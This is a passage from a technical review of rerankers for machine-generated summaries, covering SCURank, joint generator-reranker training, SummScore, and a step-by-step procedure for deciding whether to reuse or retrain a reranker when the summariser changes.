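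*SCURank* has the closest comparison on summaries, but it trained a summariser instead of a reranker. One training set held candidate summaries of 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles written by nine language models, and the other held candidates for the same articles from a single model. Without ranking the candidates, the summariser scored 43.8 ROUGE-1 with nine models and 42.3 with one. The scores were 44.8 and 44.3 when *SCURank* ordered the candidates, and 43.2 and 43.3 when ROUGE did. Using nine models instead of one thus had a small and inconsistent benefit here. The summariser trained on nine models' summaries also copied less from the articles, but that might not matter for a reranker.

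Continued training takes less compute because the reranker starts with what it has already learned. It improved Refactor slightly, but two of the three judges mostly got worse on the old generators. Those judges were trained only on new answers in the second stage. Mixing in some of the old pools might prevent these losses, and is easy if the team has kept them.

### Training the generator and reranker together

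Shen and colleagues avoid the mismatch by updating the reranker whenever the generator changes. After ordinary training of the generator, the two take turns:

1. The generator samples several summaries of each document. The reranker learns to pick the one with the highest ROUGE from among those with the lowest.
2. The reranker stays fixed while the generator trains. Each sampled summary earns a reward, the sum of its ROUGE score and its reranker score. The generator learns to make summaries with above-average rewards more likely, while continuing to learn from the references.

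To test whether alternating the training matters, Shen and colleagues also trained a reranker fully on the initial generator, then froze it while the generator learned from its scores. On CNN/DailyMail, the frozen reranker raised the new generator's average ROUGE only from 36.42 to 36.46. With alternating training, the reranker raised its generator's average from 37.93 to 38.57. The frozen reranker had therefore become almost useless, even though the new generator was a further-trained version of the one it had learned from. But this is a harsher test than an ordinary model update, because the generator had been rewarded for summaries that this particular reranker scored highly. The sampled summaries also became more alike, which left the reranker less to choose from.

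In a second experiment, the human reference always served as the good training example, and reranking lowered average ROUGE from 36.82 to 35.63. Shen and colleagues think the reranker learned to separate references from generated summaries, which doesn't help when all the candidates are generated. SimCLS also uses the reference, but it ranks the candidates against each other as well, which may be why it avoids this problem.

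Joint training requires access to the generator's weights, so it isn't possible with a commercial model that users can only query. It also takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues used eight A100 graphics processors and name the time and memory needed for sampling as a limitation. The resulting reranker is fitted to one generator and will need testing again if that generator is replaced. Joint training makes sense for a team that is training its own summariser anyway.

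### Scorers that need no labelled candidates

SummScore has no neural reranker to retrain. To set its eight weights for a new generator, Ravaut and colleagues needed candidates for at most 1,000 validation documents. With the best substitute for the human reference on each dataset, the average relative gains in ROUGE were:

| Dataset | PEGASUS, not fine-tuned | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 5.19% | 4.23% |
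| XSum | 5.24% | −10.34% |
| WikiHow | 4.37% | 2.74% |
| SAMSum | 7.27% | 6.86% |

Seven of the eight results are positive, and the largest gains are 7.27% for PEGASUS and 6.86% for ChatGPT. These figures somewhat overstate the gain to expect in practice, because the best substitute is known only after testing. On CNN/DailyMail, the article's first three sentences worked best for ChatGPT, but three substitutes built from the sentences that overlap most with the rest of the article gave small losses. A team therefore still needs some labelled pools to choose a substitute and to detect a failure like the one on XSum.

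Three raters compared SummScore's choices with PEGASUS's own for 50 CNN/DailyMail articles. On average, they found SummScore's summary more informative for 20.7 articles and PEGASUS's for 11.3, with ties for the rest. Ravaut and colleagues also tested 30 cases in which a generator fine-tuned on one dataset summarised another. The average gain was 7.5%, but only 1.3% on XSum.

*SCURank* ranks summaries by the information they contain. GPT-4o mini first breaks each candidate into short statements of single facts, called summary content units. A second model turns the units into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups units with the same meaning. Each unit earns as many points as there are units in its cluster, so facts that many candidates mention count for more. The score of a summary $s$ with units $u_1, \dots, u_m$ is

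$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|s|}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |C(u_j)|,$$

where $|C(u_j)|$ is the size of the cluster and $|s|$ is the summary's length in tokens. A 64-token summary whose three units belong to clusters of 8, 6 and 2 scores 16/8, or 2.0. A 100-token summary with one more unit, from another cluster of 2, scores 18/10, or 1.8, so the extra fact doesn't justify the extra length.

This ranking is more stable than GPTRank, which asks a language model to rank the summaries directly, when the summaries are shuffled between runs. Over five runs, the rank correlation between *SCURank*'s orderings was 0.66. GPTRank's was 0.77 when the summaries always came in the same order, but only 0.17 when they were shuffled. The paper evaluates *SCURank* mainly through the summarisers trained on its rankings. On CNN/DailyMail, summarisers trained on summaries from nine models scored 44.8 ROUGE-1 with *SCURank*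 and 43.8 with GPTRank. The paper does not test the quality of the top-ranked candidate itself.

*SCURank* is less suited to pools from one generator because its score depends on agreement between candidates and doesn't use the article. A fact mentioned by nine different models is probably important, but one mentioned in 16 samples from the same model may only reflect that model's tendencies. A false statement that the model often repeats would also score highly, so it would be sensible to add a check against the article.

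### Deciding whether to reuse or retrain

No published study seems to show how many labelled pools a team needs before it can trust an old reranker on a new summariser. The numbers and thresholds below are judgement calls, and a team with noisier labels or more at stake should raise them.

1. **Collect 1,000 labelled test pools from the new generator.** The documents should have references that neither generator has seen. As in the paired-bootstrap example, this many should determine the difference between two rerankers to within about 0.3 ROUGE-1 points. With 500 documents, the margin is about 0.5.
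2. **Measure what is there to gain.** Compare the old reranker with the generator's own choice, a length rule, SummScore and the oracle. If the oracle is less than two points above the generator's own choice, stop and use that choice. A reranker that closes a quarter of the gap would add only half a point.
3. **Collect 3,000 training pools and train a pilot reranker on them.** Train another on 3,000 of the old generator's pools for the same documents. Since the amounts are equal, the difference between the two on the test pools shows the effect of the generator. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a few thousand examples can be enough, since their model reached 86.3% on familiar data with 3,000 instructions and 87.1% with 79,000. ROUGE labels may require more.
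4. **Check whether the pilot is large enough.** Train it again on half of the new pools. If the full set is more than 0.2 points better, the pilot is probably still improving, and the team should collect more before using it as a standard.
5. **Compare the old reranker, trained on all its original data, with the best pilot.** Measure both gains from the generator's own choice.

| Result on the new generator's test pools | Decision |
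|---|---|
| The old reranker has at least 90% of the pilot's gain | Reuse it |
| It has 60 to 90% | Continue training it on a mixture of old and new pools |
| It has less than 60%, or does worse than the generator's own choice | Run the checks, then retrain on the new generator's pools |
| Neither reranker beats the generator's own choice | Use the generator's own choice, or SummScore if it does better |

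If the pilot gains less than one point, the percentages are too unstable to use. It is then reasonable to reuse the transferred reranker if the pilot beats it by no more than 0.3 points. In borderline cases, it is worth asking people to compare the two rerankers' choices, especially if the new generator is a prompted language model whose style differs from the references.

With 16 candidates per pool, the whole procedure requires 64,000 new summaries, plus 48,000 from the old generator if the team has not kept the old pools. This is a tiny fraction of the number SummaReranker's full training set required. The first two steps need only 16,000, few enough to repeat whenever the generator changes, including when a provider updates a model without changing its name.
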